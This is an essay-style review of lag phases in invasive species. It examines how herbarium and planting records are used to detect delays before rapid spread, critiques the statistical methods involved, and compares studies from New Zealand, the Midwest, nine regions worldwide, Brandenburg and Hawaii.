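# Lag phases before the explosive spread of invasive species

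## What a lag phase is and how one can arise

A lag phase is the period after a species arrives in a new region when it stays rare or local, before its numbers or range grow much faster. The rapid growth or spread that follows is the expansion phase. The biologists Jeffrey Crooks and Michael Soulé, whose 1999 book chapter on these delays shaped much later work, gave the example of cut-leaved teasel, a weed that can crowd out most native plants. According to Hawks's account of their chapter in *Why do some invasive species start to succeed only after a delay?*, the teasel reached New York before 1900, but in 1913 botanists reported it only from Albany. In the last decades of the twentieth century, it spread quickly through much of the Midwest along the interstate highways.

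Lag phases make it harder to decide which introduced species to remove. Crooks (2005), in *Lag times and exotic species*, warned that they lead people to misjudge the risk and miss the time when action would have worked. Many invaders show no lag phase. Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, found one in about a third of the plant invasions they analysed.

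### From arrival to spread

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) divides an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread, with barriers that a species has to cross. People carry the species over the first barrier, geography. Many species then remain in captivity or cultivation, though stowaways often skip that step. In the wild, individuals have to survive and reproduce over several generations, since a population can breed every year and still shrink. A species is established, or naturalised, once it reproduces and sustains itself in the wild without human help. Budgerigars bred at liberty on Tresco, in the Isles of Scilly, between 1972 and 1975, but apparently only because people gave them food and shelter, and they never became established.

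For an established population to spread, its offspring must leave the first site, then survive and breed where they land. More distant places tend to differ more from the first site, so a spreading population in effect has to establish itself repeatedly. *The spread of non-native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes dispersal, the movement of seeds or animals, from spread, which happens only where the arrivals take hold and multiply. *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science* (Soto, Balzani and colleagues, 2024) proposes using "invasive" for established populations that are spreading rapidly or have recently done so.

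A lag phase typically falls between establishment and rapid spread. Blackburn and colleagues classify a population at this stage as C3, meaning that it sustains itself but no individuals yet survive far from the point of introduction.

There is less agreement on when a lag phase starts. The glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, counts from arrival. Larkin (2012), in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, allows either introduction or establishment as the start. For a garden plant, this choice can affect the length of the lag more than the plant's biology does. Suppose people first plant a tree in 1850, it forms a self-sustaining wild population in 1900, and it starts to spread fast in 1930. Its lag is 80 years counted from introduction, or 30 counted from establishment. If the first wild plants had died out and a later introduction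 had succeeded, the records might still show a single long lag instead of two separate invasions.

### Numbers, range and discovery

The term "lag" is used for three different delays: slow growth in numbers, slow growth in range, and late discovery. Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Population growth lags in introduced species*, distinguish the first two but acknowledge that they can look the same. Either can occur without the other. For example, a plant can grow densely in one valley without spreading beyond it, or spread along a coast while remaining sparse.

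Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens (2015), in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, found that collectors in Australia took few specimens of sea rocket (*Cakile maritima*), a beach plant, for 52 years after the first record. Their statistical model showed a lag that ended in 1949. Yet the specimens from those years came from Western Australia, South Australia and Victoria, so the plant seems to have been spreading fast along the south coast while the yearly number of specimens stayed low.

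Range also has a deceptive arithmetic of its own. The simplest model of spread combines steady population growth with random movement. Once the population has filled its starting area, the model gives a front that advances at a constant speed

c = 2√(rD),

where r is the growth rate and D measures how widely individuals scatter. The occupied area is then roughly πc²t², so it grows with the square of the time t. A front that moves one kilometre a year takes in about 3 square kilometres in its first year and about 123 in its twentieth. Somebody who plots the area on a chart will see an invasion taking off, though the front has kept the same pace throughout.

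The third delay is in detection. Every survey has a detection threshold, an abundance below which it will usually miss a population. The Mediterranean fruit fly may have lived in California for more than 50 years before anyone discovered it in 1975, according to work that Crooks and Soulé cite. A herbarium specimen shows only that the species was present by the date on the label. The first specimen of the grass *Nassella trichotoma* in South Africa dates from 1952, but Hyndman and colleagues point out that farmers had known about it before 1930.

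A measured lag can be shorter or longer than the true one. If the species arrived long before its first record, the true lag was longer than the measured one. Changes in collecting effort, meaning how much people searched and collected in a given year regardless of what they found, can also make a lag look longer than it was. Effort often rises once a plant has a reputation as a pest. Records then increase faster than the plant population, so the earlier years look quiet by comparison.

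### Inherent and prolonged lags

Crooks and Soulé's main contribution was to separate delays that need a special explanation from those that do not. An inherent lag is the slow-looking start of ordinary exponential growth and needs no change in growth rate. They also counted lags that result from the way area increases as a range expands as inherent. A prolonged lag lasts longer than ordinary growth explains and ends when the species or its surroundings change. The teasel's lag was prolonged because the highways changed how far its seeds travelled.

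Take ten individuals of some introduced plant, and let the population grow by 20% a year. The time it needs to reach 10,000 is

t = ln(10,000 / 10) / ln(1.2) = 6.91 / 0.182 ≈ 38 years.

A population that starts with 10 plants and grows 20% a year will have about 62 plants after ten years, 380 after twenty and 2,400 after thirty. It gains two plants in the first year and about 1,700 in the thirty-eighth. A survey that can detect only populations of 10,000 or more will miss it for 38 years. Anyone who knows the date of introduction will then report a 38-year lag, although the growth rate never changed. A survey that can detect 1,000 plants would shorten the lag to about 25 years. The growth rate affects the lag at least as much. At 5% a year, the population would take about 142 years to reach 10,000 plants, and at 50% about 17.

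Hyndman and colleagues argue that a lag phase requires a real change of pace, from slow to much faster expansion, which must come from a change in dispersal, population growth, or both. Exponential growth by itself involves no such change, so they do not count its slow start as a lag.

They are right about the mathematics of numbers. Each plant in the example contributes as much to growth in year 1 as in year 38, and the whole history is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. An exponential curve has no inflection point, although writers sometimes place the end of the inherent lag at one. The S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, does have one halfway up, but growth begins to slow there, so it can hardly mark the start of an explosion. Where people see a bend depends on the top value of the chart's vertical axis. The line passes a tenth of the chart's height in year 13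 if the axis ends at 1,000 plants, and in year 26 if it ends at 10,000.

The 38 years still matter to a land manager who could have pulled up ten plants and now faces 10,000. Crooks and Soulé's term is useful for that wait, as long as nobody looks for an event that ended it. Hawks treats the inherent lag as a kind of null hypothesis, the delay to expect if nothing special happened, and this seems the best use for it.

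The objection is weaker for geographic range. A review by Liebhold and Tobin describes most introduced insects as spreading partly by occasional long jumps, which start isolated colonies. The colonies grow and merge, and the invasion speeds up greatly. If each individual has the same tiny chance of making such a jump every year, jumps are rare while the population is small and become more frequent as it grows. Spread then accelerates without any change in the growth rate or in how individuals disperse.

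To call a lag prolonged, one needs an expected growth curve to compare with the observed one. Kelly and colleagues made this comparison for 36 introduced populations of ungulates (hoofed mammals such as deer, goats and camels). They calculated how fast each population would double if nothing restrained it, using the number of founders, the lifespan, the age at maturity and the number of young per female, and compared that with the doubling time implied by actual counts. The reindeer on St Matthew Island, Alaska, went from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.5 years against an expected 2.4. Chinese water deer in England multiplied by almost the same factor, from 19 to 4,000, but took 96 years, doubling every 12.4 years against an expected 1.5.

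By this test, 17 of the 36 populations lagged significantly. But most of the studies behind this result had only two counts, one at the start and one later, which give an average growth rate and can't show whether a slow spell was followed by a fast one. A deer population that grew slowly but steadily for a century would count as lagging, and so would one that grew fast and then stayed at the limit of its food supply. The test therefore shows that the 17 populations grew more slowly than they could have, but not that they all had a lag phase followed by an expansion phase.

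The gypsy moth illustrates how the two kinds of lag can add up. In 1868 or 1869 an amateur naturalist named Trouvelot accidentally released gypsy moths from his backyard in Medford, Massachusetts. The first outbreak was reported in 1880, when a later resident of the same house noticed large numbers of caterpillars. Liebhold and Tobin (2006), in *Growth of newly established alien populations*, compared this history with the simple model of growth and random movement. They assumed that at most about one egg mass escaped, and that neighbours would notice the moths at roughly a thousand times the starting density. The model gave a delay of three or four years, but the actual delay was 11 or 12, so ordinary growth accounts for perhaps a third of it. This estimate is rough because nobody knows how many moths escaped, but Liebhold and Tobin suspect that the rest of the delay came from chance and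 from the difficulty of growing at low density.

### What can hold a population down

That difficulty, called an Allee effect, is lower growth per individual when a population is small or sparse, for instance because individuals fail to find mates. A strong Allee effect makes a population shrink when it is below some threshold size, while a weak one only slows its growth. Crooks and Soulé place the Allee effect among the prolonged lags, where it fits a little awkwardly because a population under a weak Allee effect can grow out of the lag without outside help. Hawks remarks that one might as well call this delay intrinsic.

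Other explanations are genetic. A species may arrive poorly suited to its new home and spread only after post-introduction adaptation, which is evolution by natural selection in the new range. In 1999, Crooks and Soulé thought this plausible but knew of essentially no demonstrated case. They also thought it could be slow because, by the rough estimates they relied on, chance has more influence than selection until a population reaches about a thousand. A faster source of variation is genetic admixture, which is interbreeding between previously separate populations of one species, often brought together when people introduce them from different places.

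The obstacle may also be in the environment, which may lack a partner the species depends on, such as a pollinator, or have an unsuitable climate. Such a lag ends when the partner arrives or the weather changes. Robeck and colleagues suggest that for many plants it ends when a few seeds reach a place with a better climate. The change that ends a lag phase is called its trigger. Kelly and colleagues report that heath banksia, a shrub adapted to fire, stayed in a lag phase in South Africa for over 40 years, until several fires caused a sudden increase. Vander Zanden and co-authors use the term "sleeper population" for an established population that stays at low abundance until a change in its environment sets off an outbreak.

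The last candidate is detection: the population was growing or spreading all along, and the records missed it.

Several of these causes can act at once, and some reinforce each other. Crooks and Soulé expected this of population size and adaptation, since a small population produces few useful variants and a poorly adapted one stays small. A small population also stays below most detection thresholds, so people see neither the lag nor the start of its end. This makes the causes hard to isolate afterwards. Kelly and colleagues found that none of the factors they tested in ungulates (rainfall, dry seasons, gestation, predators, competitors and hunting) explained which populations lagged or by how much. They concluded that the causes differ between populations. They may be right, but a sample of 36, most with only two counts, could easily have missed a cause that many of the populations shared.

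## How often lags appear in records of plant collections

Most estimates of how common lag phases are come from herbarium specimens, which are pressed plants mounted on paper and labelled with the place and date of collection. Databases now hold the details of a great many specimens. These records are often the only evidence from the early years of an invasion, because people rarely monitor a plant before it starts to spread.

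If collectors pick up plants roughly as they come across them, a plant that becomes ten times more common should appear about ten times as often among a year's specimens. The yearly count can then indicate how abundant the plant is or how widely it grows. But botanists choose what to collect, and Hyndman and colleagues point out that they differ in their motives, where they travel and what their institutions want. Certain herbaria did not welcome weeds in some periods and made a special effort to gather introduced plants in others.

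### How collecting can produce a false lag

Suppose one species always makes up one in every thousand introduced plants in a region. Botanists collect 500 introduced plants a year until 1950 and 5,000 a year after that. They will find the species about once every two years at first, and then five times a year. A chart of these records will stay low for decades and then rise tenfold, although only the collecting effort has changed.

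The usual remedy is to divide each year's count by the number of specimens of all introduced plants collected that year. In the example, this gives a constant share of one in a thousand, and the false lag disappears. But this doesn't help when collectors seek out a plant because it has become known as a pest, since its share then rises whether or not it is spreading.

Dividing a species' specimen count by the count for all introduced plants can also hide real growth. Larkin found that introduced plants made up a growing proportion of all specimens in both Midwestern databases he used. If introduced plants as a group are spreading, a species that spreads at the group's average pace keeps a constant share and appears not to be spreading.

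Missing early records can distort a lag in either direction. If the first specimen is late, the lag looks too short. The first Australian specimen of *Cakile edentula*, an American sea rocket, carries a note that the plant had already grown wild there for 20 years. Larkin calculated a lag of only seven years for Siberian elm in northern Wisconsin, and thought it improbable that a long-lived tree could naturalise and become invasive so fast. Written reports can supply some of the missing records. Botany One's *New Modelling Reveals Opportunities to Blunt Plant Invasions* describes work by the ecologist Ni, who found a longer lag than some recent studies had and suggested that those studies had left out early reports in the literature.

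A gap after the first specimen has the opposite effect. If a herbarium has one sheet from 1880 and the next from 1940, a flat line fits the years between them perfectly because there are no specimens from that period, even though the plant could have been increasing for most of it.

The last years of a record are also unreliable, because specimens may not be identified and reported until long after they are collected. Faccenda and Daehler (2025), in *Long delays in identification and publication of naturalized species*, studied this delay among introduced grasses in Hawaii. Faccenda's dissertation, *Plant Invasions In Hawai‘i*, covers 269 species and reports an average of 27 years between the first specimen of a naturalised grass and its publication. Correct identification took 18 years on average, but the median was only four, so a minority of difficult specimens account for most of that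 delay.

Such a backlog makes recent invasions look rarer than they are. The Wildlife Society's *Are biological invasions slowing down* reports that Kelsey Brock, who once recorded new invasive species in Hawaii for her job, began to study the problem when a published forecast of a slowdown on Pacific islands did not match what she and her mentors saw in the field. For lag phases, a backlog means an expansion can be well under way before the records show it. Larkin therefore left out specimens collected after 2008, and Robeck and colleagues used no records from after 2013.

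### Fitting a bend to the running total

Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, set out to separate real lags from the effects of changes in collecting effort. Using herbarium records for 105 weed species in New Zealand, they divided each species' yearly count by the count for all introduced plants and kept a running total of the results. If botanists search at a constant rate for a plant that isn't becoming more common, the running total climbs in a straight line. A lag phase followed by an expansion phase should appear as a straight line that bends upwards.

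To find the bend, they tried each possible year, fitting a straight line before it and a second line or curve after it, and kept the year with the smallest total error. They tried four shapes for the second part: a straight line, an exponential curve, an S-shaped logistic curve, and the von Bertalanffy curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. They chose between the models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Nearly all the species had a lag phase, with an average length of about 20 to 30 years.

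Larkin applied the method to 151 plants that were invasive or potentially invasive in northern Wisconsin, southern Wisconsin and the area around southern Lake Michigan. He excluded a species from any region where it had fewer than 15 specimen records, which left 257 series, each for one species in one region. He found lags in 197 of them, or 77%. The lags lasted from 3 to 140 years, with a mean of 47.

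Woody plants had shorter lags than short-lived herbs, the opposite of what Larkin had expected. Lags for shrubs averaged about 32 years, perhaps because gardeners had planted them widely and birds carry their seeds. Together, his explanatory factors accounted for only about a third of the variation in lag length, so they would be little use in predicting how long a newly arrived plant will take to start spreading rapidly.

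### Why cumulative records mislead

Hyndman and colleagues argued that the high percentages came largely from the statistical method. Suppose botanists collect a plant twice a year on average, with no trend, but one year they happen to collect six. The running total is then four above its expected value, and it stays four too high in every later year unless chance shortfalls cancel the surplus. Ordinary regression treats the later totals as independent evidence even though they all include the same surplus, so it understates the uncertainty and may strongly support a bend that arose by chance. Econometricians call this spurious regression.

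They also objected that in all four curves, botanists suddenly collect the plant at a much higher rate as soon as the lag ends, even though a population that has just begun to grow faster is still about as small as before. The logistic and von Bertalanffy curves, which fitted best in both studies, also level off. This would mean that botanists eventually stop collecting the plant altogether, which makes little sense once it has become common.

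Their own model uses the yearly counts directly:

n(t) ~ Poisson(N(t) · exp f(t)).

Here n(t) is the number of specimens of the plant from year t, and N(t) is the number of specimens of all introduced plants from that year, which measures collecting effort. The plant's expected share of those specimens is exp f(t). An exponential is always positive, so the share can't fall below zero. For a share of one in a thousand, f(t) is about −6.9. If botanists collected 2,000 specimens of introduced plants that year, the model predicts an average of two specimens of this plant.

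The Poisson distribution describes how counts of independent events vary around their average. If the average is two specimens a year, the probability of a year without any is about 14%. In a year when only 200 introduced plants were collected, the average falls to 0.2 and the probability of finding none rises to 82%. A year without specimens in the nineteenth century, when few people were collecting, is therefore much weaker evidence of how common the plant was than one in the 1980s.

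The function f(t) describes how the share changes over time. It is flat up to some year and then follows one or more straight segments, joined at points called knots. On this scale a slope of 0.1 means that the share grows by about 10.5% a year and doubles in seven years. The Akaike criterion again determines the number and position of the knots. Hyndman and colleagues also fitted a model that stays flat throughout. They concluded that a plant had a lag phase if the best model had at least one knot and rose after the first knot.

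Crooks and Soulé would call steady exponential growth from the start an inherent lag. Such growth should put the first knot close to the first record, making the measured lag almost zero. Three of the Midwestern series had lags of much less than a year, which were statistically significant but biologically meaningless. Hyndman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can still produce a false lag for plants that spread very slowly.

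They reanalysed the data from both earlier studies, first including all empty years and then treating them as missing. The table gives the share of series with a lag and the mean lag length.

| Records | Running totals | Yearly counts | Yearly counts without empty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 191 series | at least 95%, about 20–30 years | 28%, 25 years | 12%, 39 years |
| Upper Midwest, 257 series | 77%, 47 years | 40%, 33 years | 25%, 37 years |

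*Holcus lanatus*, a pasture grass, shows why the empty years matter. On New Zealand's South Island, Aikio and colleagues had estimated a lag of 91 years for it, and the new model gave 92. But there were only 50 specimens, with a gap of more than six decades. When Hyndman and colleagues treated the empty years as missing, the lag disappeared. But leaving out every empty year goes too far. If botanists collected thousands of introduced plants in a year and none was this grass, that is evidence that it was uncommon. Leaving out such years makes its early share look too high, which can hide a true lag, so the lowest percentages in the table are probably too low.

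A lag can be misleading even when there are many specimens. The sea rocket *Cakile maritima* has 603 records in Australia, a lot for a region outside Europe, and its 52-year lag shrank by only one year when Hyndman and colleagues left out the years without specimens. Yet the plant seems to have been spreading fast along the south coast during this "lag". The model had probably found a real change in the number of specimens, but it was a mistake to treat this as a change in the pace of spread. A map of where the specimens came from was enough to reveal the mistake.

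The 28% and 40% figures also do not give the true frequency of lags. With as few as 15 specimens spread over many decades, a real but short lag will usually go undetected. Some of the lags that remain after the reanalysis may only reflect growing attention to a weed. Still, the reanalysis shows that these collections give little support to the idea that most invasive plants go through a lag phase.

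Ecologists still infer lags from running totals, as two 2026 studies of marine animals do. *Spatial Patterns of the Marine Alien Gastropod Rapana venosa Invasion* divides the history of a predatory sea snail in the Black Sea into arrival, establishment and expansion. The running total of records rose by about one a year until 1959, two a year until 2003 and ten a year after that. A general increase in reporting since 2003 would also make the curve steeper. *Mapping Gaps in Current Knowledge on the Biology and Ecology* counts newly occupied map squares for five Mediterranean fishes and describes an initial lag in two of them. Counting squares measures spread better because repeated finds in one place don't add to the total, but a square is still counted only when somebody reports the fish there.

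### Nine regions and 5,711 series

Robeck and colleagues applied the yearly model on a much larger scale. They collected records of naturalised plants from Australia, the two main islands of New Zealand, Madagascar, South Africa, Japan, Great Britain, Ireland and the United States. Of 12,538 series, each again for one species in one region, they kept the 5,711 with at least 15 usable records. These covered 3,505 species.

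Lags appeared in 1,998 series of plant collection records, or 35% of the total. The figure ranged from 24% on New Zealand's North Island to 40% in the United States. Lags lasted about 40 years on average, with a median of 34. Very long lags were unusual except in Britain, where 13% of species had lags of more than a century.

The longest lag was 320 years, for the sycamore (*Acer pseudoplatanus*) in Britain, counted from a first record in 1613. This estimate may be unreliable because few people were probably collecting introduced plants in seventeenth-century Britain, so the model has almost no data for much of the period. Hyndman and colleagues had warned that their correction for collecting effort might make errors worse in very old invasions, where the only data come from a few keen botanists.

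The longest possible lag also depends on how far back the records go. The longest lag in Japan was 80 years, for a plant first recorded in 1894, and the longest on New Zealand's North Island was 48 years, for one first recorded in 1937. Australia's longest was 221 years, for the grass *Nassella trichotoma*, first recorded in 1770. James Cook visited that year, 18 years before the first British settlement, so an error in the record's date or place seems more likely than a lag of two centuries.

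Some of the differences between regions may be real. Robeck and colleagues suggest that people carried fewer seeds inland in Australia, where most large cities are on the coast and few transport links cross the interior. In South Africa, many introduced plants came from similar climates, which might have helped them spread sooner. The regions also differ in their history of plant collecting, and the analysis can't separate the effects of that history from biological ones.

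Of 1,292 species that grow in several regions, 12% had a lag in every region, 58% had one in some regions but not in others, and 30% never had one. Robeck and colleagues conclude that for most species the region matters more than the plant's inherent qualities. They also think it might be easier to identify species that never lag, since these seemed more consistent.

The first conclusion is plausible, but the percentages are close to what chance would give. Suppose every species had an independent 35% chance of a lag in each region. Of the species in two regions, 12% would lag in both, 46% in one and 42% in neither. Of those in three regions, 4% would lag in all, 68% in some and 27% in none. The 1,292 species grew in an average of about 2.7 regions, so roughly 60% should vary between regions even if neither the region nor the species mattered. Species without lags look more consistent mainly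 because most series have no lag. Slightly more species always lag than chance would predict, which may reflect a real effect of the species.

The effects of particular traits were also weak. Annual plants that fertilise themselves were less likely to have a lag, which makes sense because they grow quickly and need no partner. Of the lags of more than a century with trait data, 63% were in perennials. But none of the traits predicted how long a lag lasted.

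### Do plants spread when they reach a better climate?

The study also aimed to test what Robeck and colleagues call climate discovery, their suggestion that a lag ends once some seeds reach a more suitable climate. If they are right, the climate where a species grew during its lag phase should differ from the climate where it grew afterwards.

They could test this for 553 series, which had lags of at least five years and at least 15 records from each phase. For every record they looked up eight measures of the local climate, including the average temperature, the rainfall in the driest quarter and the variation between seasons. They then calculated the average climate of each phase and the distance between the two:

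D = √((x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ)),

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages and S describes how the climate measures vary and move together within the phases. This is the Mahalanobis distance. It counts a difference of two degrees as large if a plant's records all lie within one degree of each other, and as small if they range over fifteen. It also avoids counting the same difference twice when two measures are closely related.

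To test whether each distance was larger than expected by chance, they shuffled the records between the two phases 1,000 times. In 446 of the 553 series, or 81%, the real distance was at least as large as 95% of the shuffled ones. On average, 44% of the records from the expansion phase fell outside the range of climates from the lag phase. In most regions the plants had moved into colder places. South Africa was an exception, with a significant shift in only 6 of 27 series.

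The shuffling test is easy to pass because a plant in its lag phase often grows in only one part of a country, where the climate is much the same everywhere. When it spreads, it will reach other climates whether or not climate had anything to do with the end of the lag. To address this, Robeck and colleagues added a control group of 1,849 series without a lag. They split each series at random into an earlier and a later part, as if a lag had ended there, and measured the distance between the parts in the same way. The distances were significantly smaller than in the plants with lags. In the United States, Britain and Australia, plants that expanded further geographically also tended to enter fewer new climates, so distance travelled alone doesn't explain the result.

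This is better evidence than the 81%, but the two groups differ in ways that could produce the same result, including the number of early records. Across all regions, the comparison had about 61,000 records from lag phases and 1.5 million from expansion phases, so only 4% came from lag phases. A random split will usually put a far larger share in the early part. Averages from small samples are less accurate, which tends to increase the distance between them. Robeck and colleagues found smaller distances where they had more records from the lag phase, and acknowledged that better sampling might be the reason.

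The control group may also have included plants that were hardly spreading, because under the model's rules a plant whose share of the specimens never rose has no lag. Some of these plants may have spread at the average pace of introduced plants, but others may have stayed where they were and would have had little chance to enter a new climate.

Even a perfect control would not identify the cause. If a new road or an adaptation ended a lag, the plant would spread faster and reach new climates as a result. Robeck and colleagues say they can't rule out sampling problems or evolution in the new range. They used climate data from a single period, 1950 to 2000, to avoid mistaking a warming climate for movement by the plants. As a result, they couldn't test whether warming ended some of the lags.

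Coutts, Helmstedt and Bennett (2018), in *Invasion lags*, simulated a population spreading across a fragmented landscape and ended its lag with a sudden change in dispersal. They could barely predict the lags, even though they controlled everything in the simulation. They also found a real risk of crediting a mechanism with ending a lag merely because the two coincided.

Later work sometimes treats the climate result as firmer than it is. *Dark invasions as cryptic components of biological invasions*, a 2026 preprint by Sun, Everts and colleagues, cites it as showing that species can remain in a lag phase while occupying only part of their potential niche, and that spread often begins once dispersal or environmental constraints relax. The original abstract says only that climate discovery "may play a role".

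### Lags that have not ended

The model can detect a lag only after it has ended. A plant that has been rare for a century and is still rare has a flat line throughout, so the model classifies it as having no lag. So the 65% of series in which Robeck and colleagues found no lag don't all belong to plants that spread promptly. In *Effective ecology*, a post about the study, Robeck's team wrote that some of the species without lags may still be dormant.

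The requirement of 15 records excludes more plants that are in a lag phase, because botanists seldom collect them. It removed 6,827 of the 12,538 series, more than half, though many of the excluded plants may have arrived recently or grow where few people collect. But the 35% applies only to plants common enough to test, and the proportion of all naturalised plants that have had a lag phase or are in one now could be a good deal higher.

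Recent arrivals also can't have long lags yet. Larkin gives the example of two species of baby's breath in northern Wisconsin. The first specimen of one dates from 1903 and that of the other from 1960, so the longest lag he could have found for the second was 57 years shorter. To check how much this mattered, he repeated his analysis with only the first 50 years of each series. About half of the lags in the full records disappeared. Some had to, because they lasted longer than 50 years. For the plants whose lags disappeared, the first 50 years of records gave no sign of the expansion that later records show.

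Survival analysis can account for lags that haven't ended yet, just as it accounts for patients who are still alive at the end of a medical study. Larkin used it to compare plants with different traits. Duncan (2021), in *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations*, recommends using its hazard function to study the earlier delay between introduction and naturalisation. The hazard is the chance that a delay ends in a given year if it hasn't already ended.

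If 100 plant species all arrived 50 years ago and 30 have ended their lags, after 20 years on average, that average leaves out the 70 still in their lag phase. The 100 species have spent a total of 30 × 20 + 70 × 50 = 4,100 years in lag, and 30 lags have ended, so the hazard, or chance that a lag ends in a given year, is about 0.7%. If that rate stayed constant, half of the species would still be in lag after 95 years. But the rate may change, and some of the 70 may never spread, though no statistical method can tell which from a flat record alone.

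The same difficulty affects a recent estimate from New Zealand. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* (2025) uses more than 130 years of nursery catalogues, which date introductions more directly than herbarium labels do. Of 1,395 ornamental species on sale, 340 had naturalised by 2020, after an average of 60 years. That average excludes the other 1,055. Because strict limits on new ornamental plants are only about 30 years old, many species that now grow only in gardens are likely to naturalise in the coming decades, according to the study. Of the 340 naturalised species, those that went on to invade natural areas had taken less time to naturalise than the rest.

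## Delays measured from planting dates in Brandenburg and Hawaii

For deliberately introduced plants, garden lists and planting records can give an earlier starting date than herbarium specimens. Using such records, Kowarik (1995) found in *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?* that introduced trees and shrubs around Berlin took about 150 years on average to escape from cultivation. Daehler (2009) used similar records in *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* and found that, in a valley near Honolulu, woody plants that later became pests took 14 years.

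In both studies, the delay ends when a plant first grows wild from its own seed or shoots. Rapid spread may come much later or never, so these delays cover only the first part of a lag phase counted from introduction.

### Garden lists and floras in Brandenburg

Kowarik counted 210 non-native woody species that had begun to spread in Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg since 1780: 70 trees, 132 shrubs and 8 climbers. For the 184 species with a known date of first spread, the delay between first cultivation and first spread averaged 147 years. Daehler quotes separate averages of 170 years for trees and 131 years for shrubs from another of Kowarik's 1995 papers.

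The planting dates come from old books on gardening and forestry, the earliest from 1594. Many of the dates of first spread come from floras, books that list the plants of a region. The first flora to separate Berlin's wild plants from its cultivated ones appeared only in 1787, according to *Prevalence of alien versus native species of woody plants in Berlin* (Kowarik, von der Lippe and Cierjacks, 2013). If a tree on a 1594 garden list had seeded itself into a nearby hedge by 1610, its measured delay would still be at least 193 years.

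Something like this seems to have happened with several species. *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation* (Brändle and Brandl, 2012) gives Kowarik's delays for 53 species and the number of years since each was first grown in the region. Together, these figures put the first wild record of seven species, including the apple, the pear, the lilac and the horse chestnut, in 1787. The apple's delay of 124 years is the time between a book of 1663 and a flora of 1787. People had grown apples since the Middle Ages, and the trees had probably been seeding themselves for much of that time.

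Eighteen of the 53 species arrived after 1787, so the lack of an earlier flora can't have affected them. Their average delay is 103 years, compared with 153 for all 53, though recent arrivals can't yet show very long delays. Floras could also be decades apart, as Daehler points out, so any date taken from them is approximate.

The difference between trees and shrubs may also come from the dates, rather than from trees maturing later. Brändle and Brandl found no significant difference between the two groups once they allowed for the time since introduction. The trees in their table had been in the region about 80 years longer than the shrubs, on average.

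They did find shorter delays in polyploids, plants with more than two sets of chromosomes, and suggest that the extra sets help a plant adapt. But only 12 of the 53 species were polyploid. Three of those belong to one genus, and another two are among the seven species first recorded as wild in 1787.

### Yearly searches in a Hawaiian valley

In 1919 Harold Lyon, a botanist working for Hawaii's sugar planters, began planting hundreds of introduced species in the Manoa Valley. He wanted to restore forest on damaged watersheds and was particularly interested in plants that could establish themselves. The site covered 111 hectares of degraded forest and old cane fields. Workers typically planted 6 to 30 individuals of each species, weeded around them at first, and then mostly left them alone.

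Lyon and the grounds manager, Ed Caum, searched the valley for escaping plants and reported on them every year from 1921 to 1950. The site later became the Lyon Arboretum, whose staff continued to note new escapes. Daehler and a colleague surveyed it systematically in 2006.

Daehler used these records to date the first escape of 23 species that later became pests. The 21 woody species escaped 2 to 22 years after planting. The average of 5 years for herbs comes from only two species, a fern that took 4 years and a heliconia that took 6. None of the 23 began to spread between 23 and 89 years after planting.

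Part of each delay is the time a plant needs to mature. Daehler estimates that the woody species first reproduce 2 to 10 years after planting. Daehler concludes that all the invaders began spreading within a few years of maturity, but the paper's table does not support this for many of them. Strawberry guava can reproduce after three or four years, yet the first report of its escape came 18 years after planting. For 11 of the 21 woody species, the delay was at least ten years longer than the highest estimate of their time to maturity.

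Sixteen of the 23 first escapes fall between 1937 and 1943, although planting dates ranged from 1920 to 1935. Lyon and Caum may have started looking harder in those years, or conditions in the valley may have improved for seedlings. Three species planted after 1978 escaped within 2, 2 and 4 years. That is a small sample, but if the searches of the 1920s and early 1930s missed some seedlings, even the 14-year average is too long.

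### Possible reasons for the tenfold gap

The two sets of delays do not overlap. The slowest of the Hawaiian pests escaped after 22 years, and the fastest of the 53 species in Brandenburg escaped after 29 years.

Daehler suggests that invasions may start faster in the tropics, where plants can grow all year and cold rarely limits them. Earlier maturity can't account for much of the gap. Black cherry, an American tree that foresters planted widely in Germany, can fruit there at seven years old, which is within the Hawaiian range. Frost could still hold a species back by killing its seedlings.

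Comparisons with other regions give little support to climate as the main cause. An Australian study that Daehler cites, based on planting lists and herbarium specimens, found that the most common delay was 149 years, although most of Australia is far warmer than Brandenburg. *Species that invade natural areas have shorter lag times* reports an average of 60 years for mostly temperate New Zealand. Robeck and colleagues found average lags of 39 years in Madagascar and 54 in Britain. Those lags are measured to a later point, the start of fast spread, but if delays were generally ten times shorter in the tropics, there ought to be some sign of it in them too.

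A related explanation is that Europe has warmed. Kowarik notes that many of the species that escaped late grow best in warm conditions, that the region's climate has become milder since the mid-nineteenth century, and that the city of Berlin adds further heat. Warming could well explain the peach's 415-year delay, the longest in the table, but it can hardly explain the 324-year delay of northern white cedar, which grows wild in eastern Canada.

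The planting sites also differed. Lyon's plants stood in recovering vegetation close to natural or semi-natural land, while many of Berlin's first specimens grew in gardens. Distance can greatly delay a tree's spread. Kowarik describes black cherries planted in farm hedges near Hanover in the early 1950s. About 41 years later, their farthest wild offspring stood 900 metres from the hedges. At that pace, a tree in the middle of a large city might need centuries to reach the nearest forest.

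But plants growing wild within Berlin also counted, and 78 of the 210 species had escaped only there. In the same paper, Kowarik wrote that it might be only a matter of time before the empress tree spread in Berlin too. According to a footnote, the first wild one was found on 7 October 1995 against a house wall in Friedrichstrasse, in the city centre.

Open ground may have mattered more than distance. Kowarik attributes many of the late escapes partly to the Second World War, which left Berlin full of ruins where seedlings had few competitors. The dates fit this explanation well, as 18 of the 53 species were first recorded growing wild in 1952 or later, and only one between 1910 and 1951. The dates also fit an increase in searching, since eight of those 18 records date from 1973 or later, and Kowarik and colleagues mention that ecologists have studied almost every type of land in Berlin since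 the 1970s.

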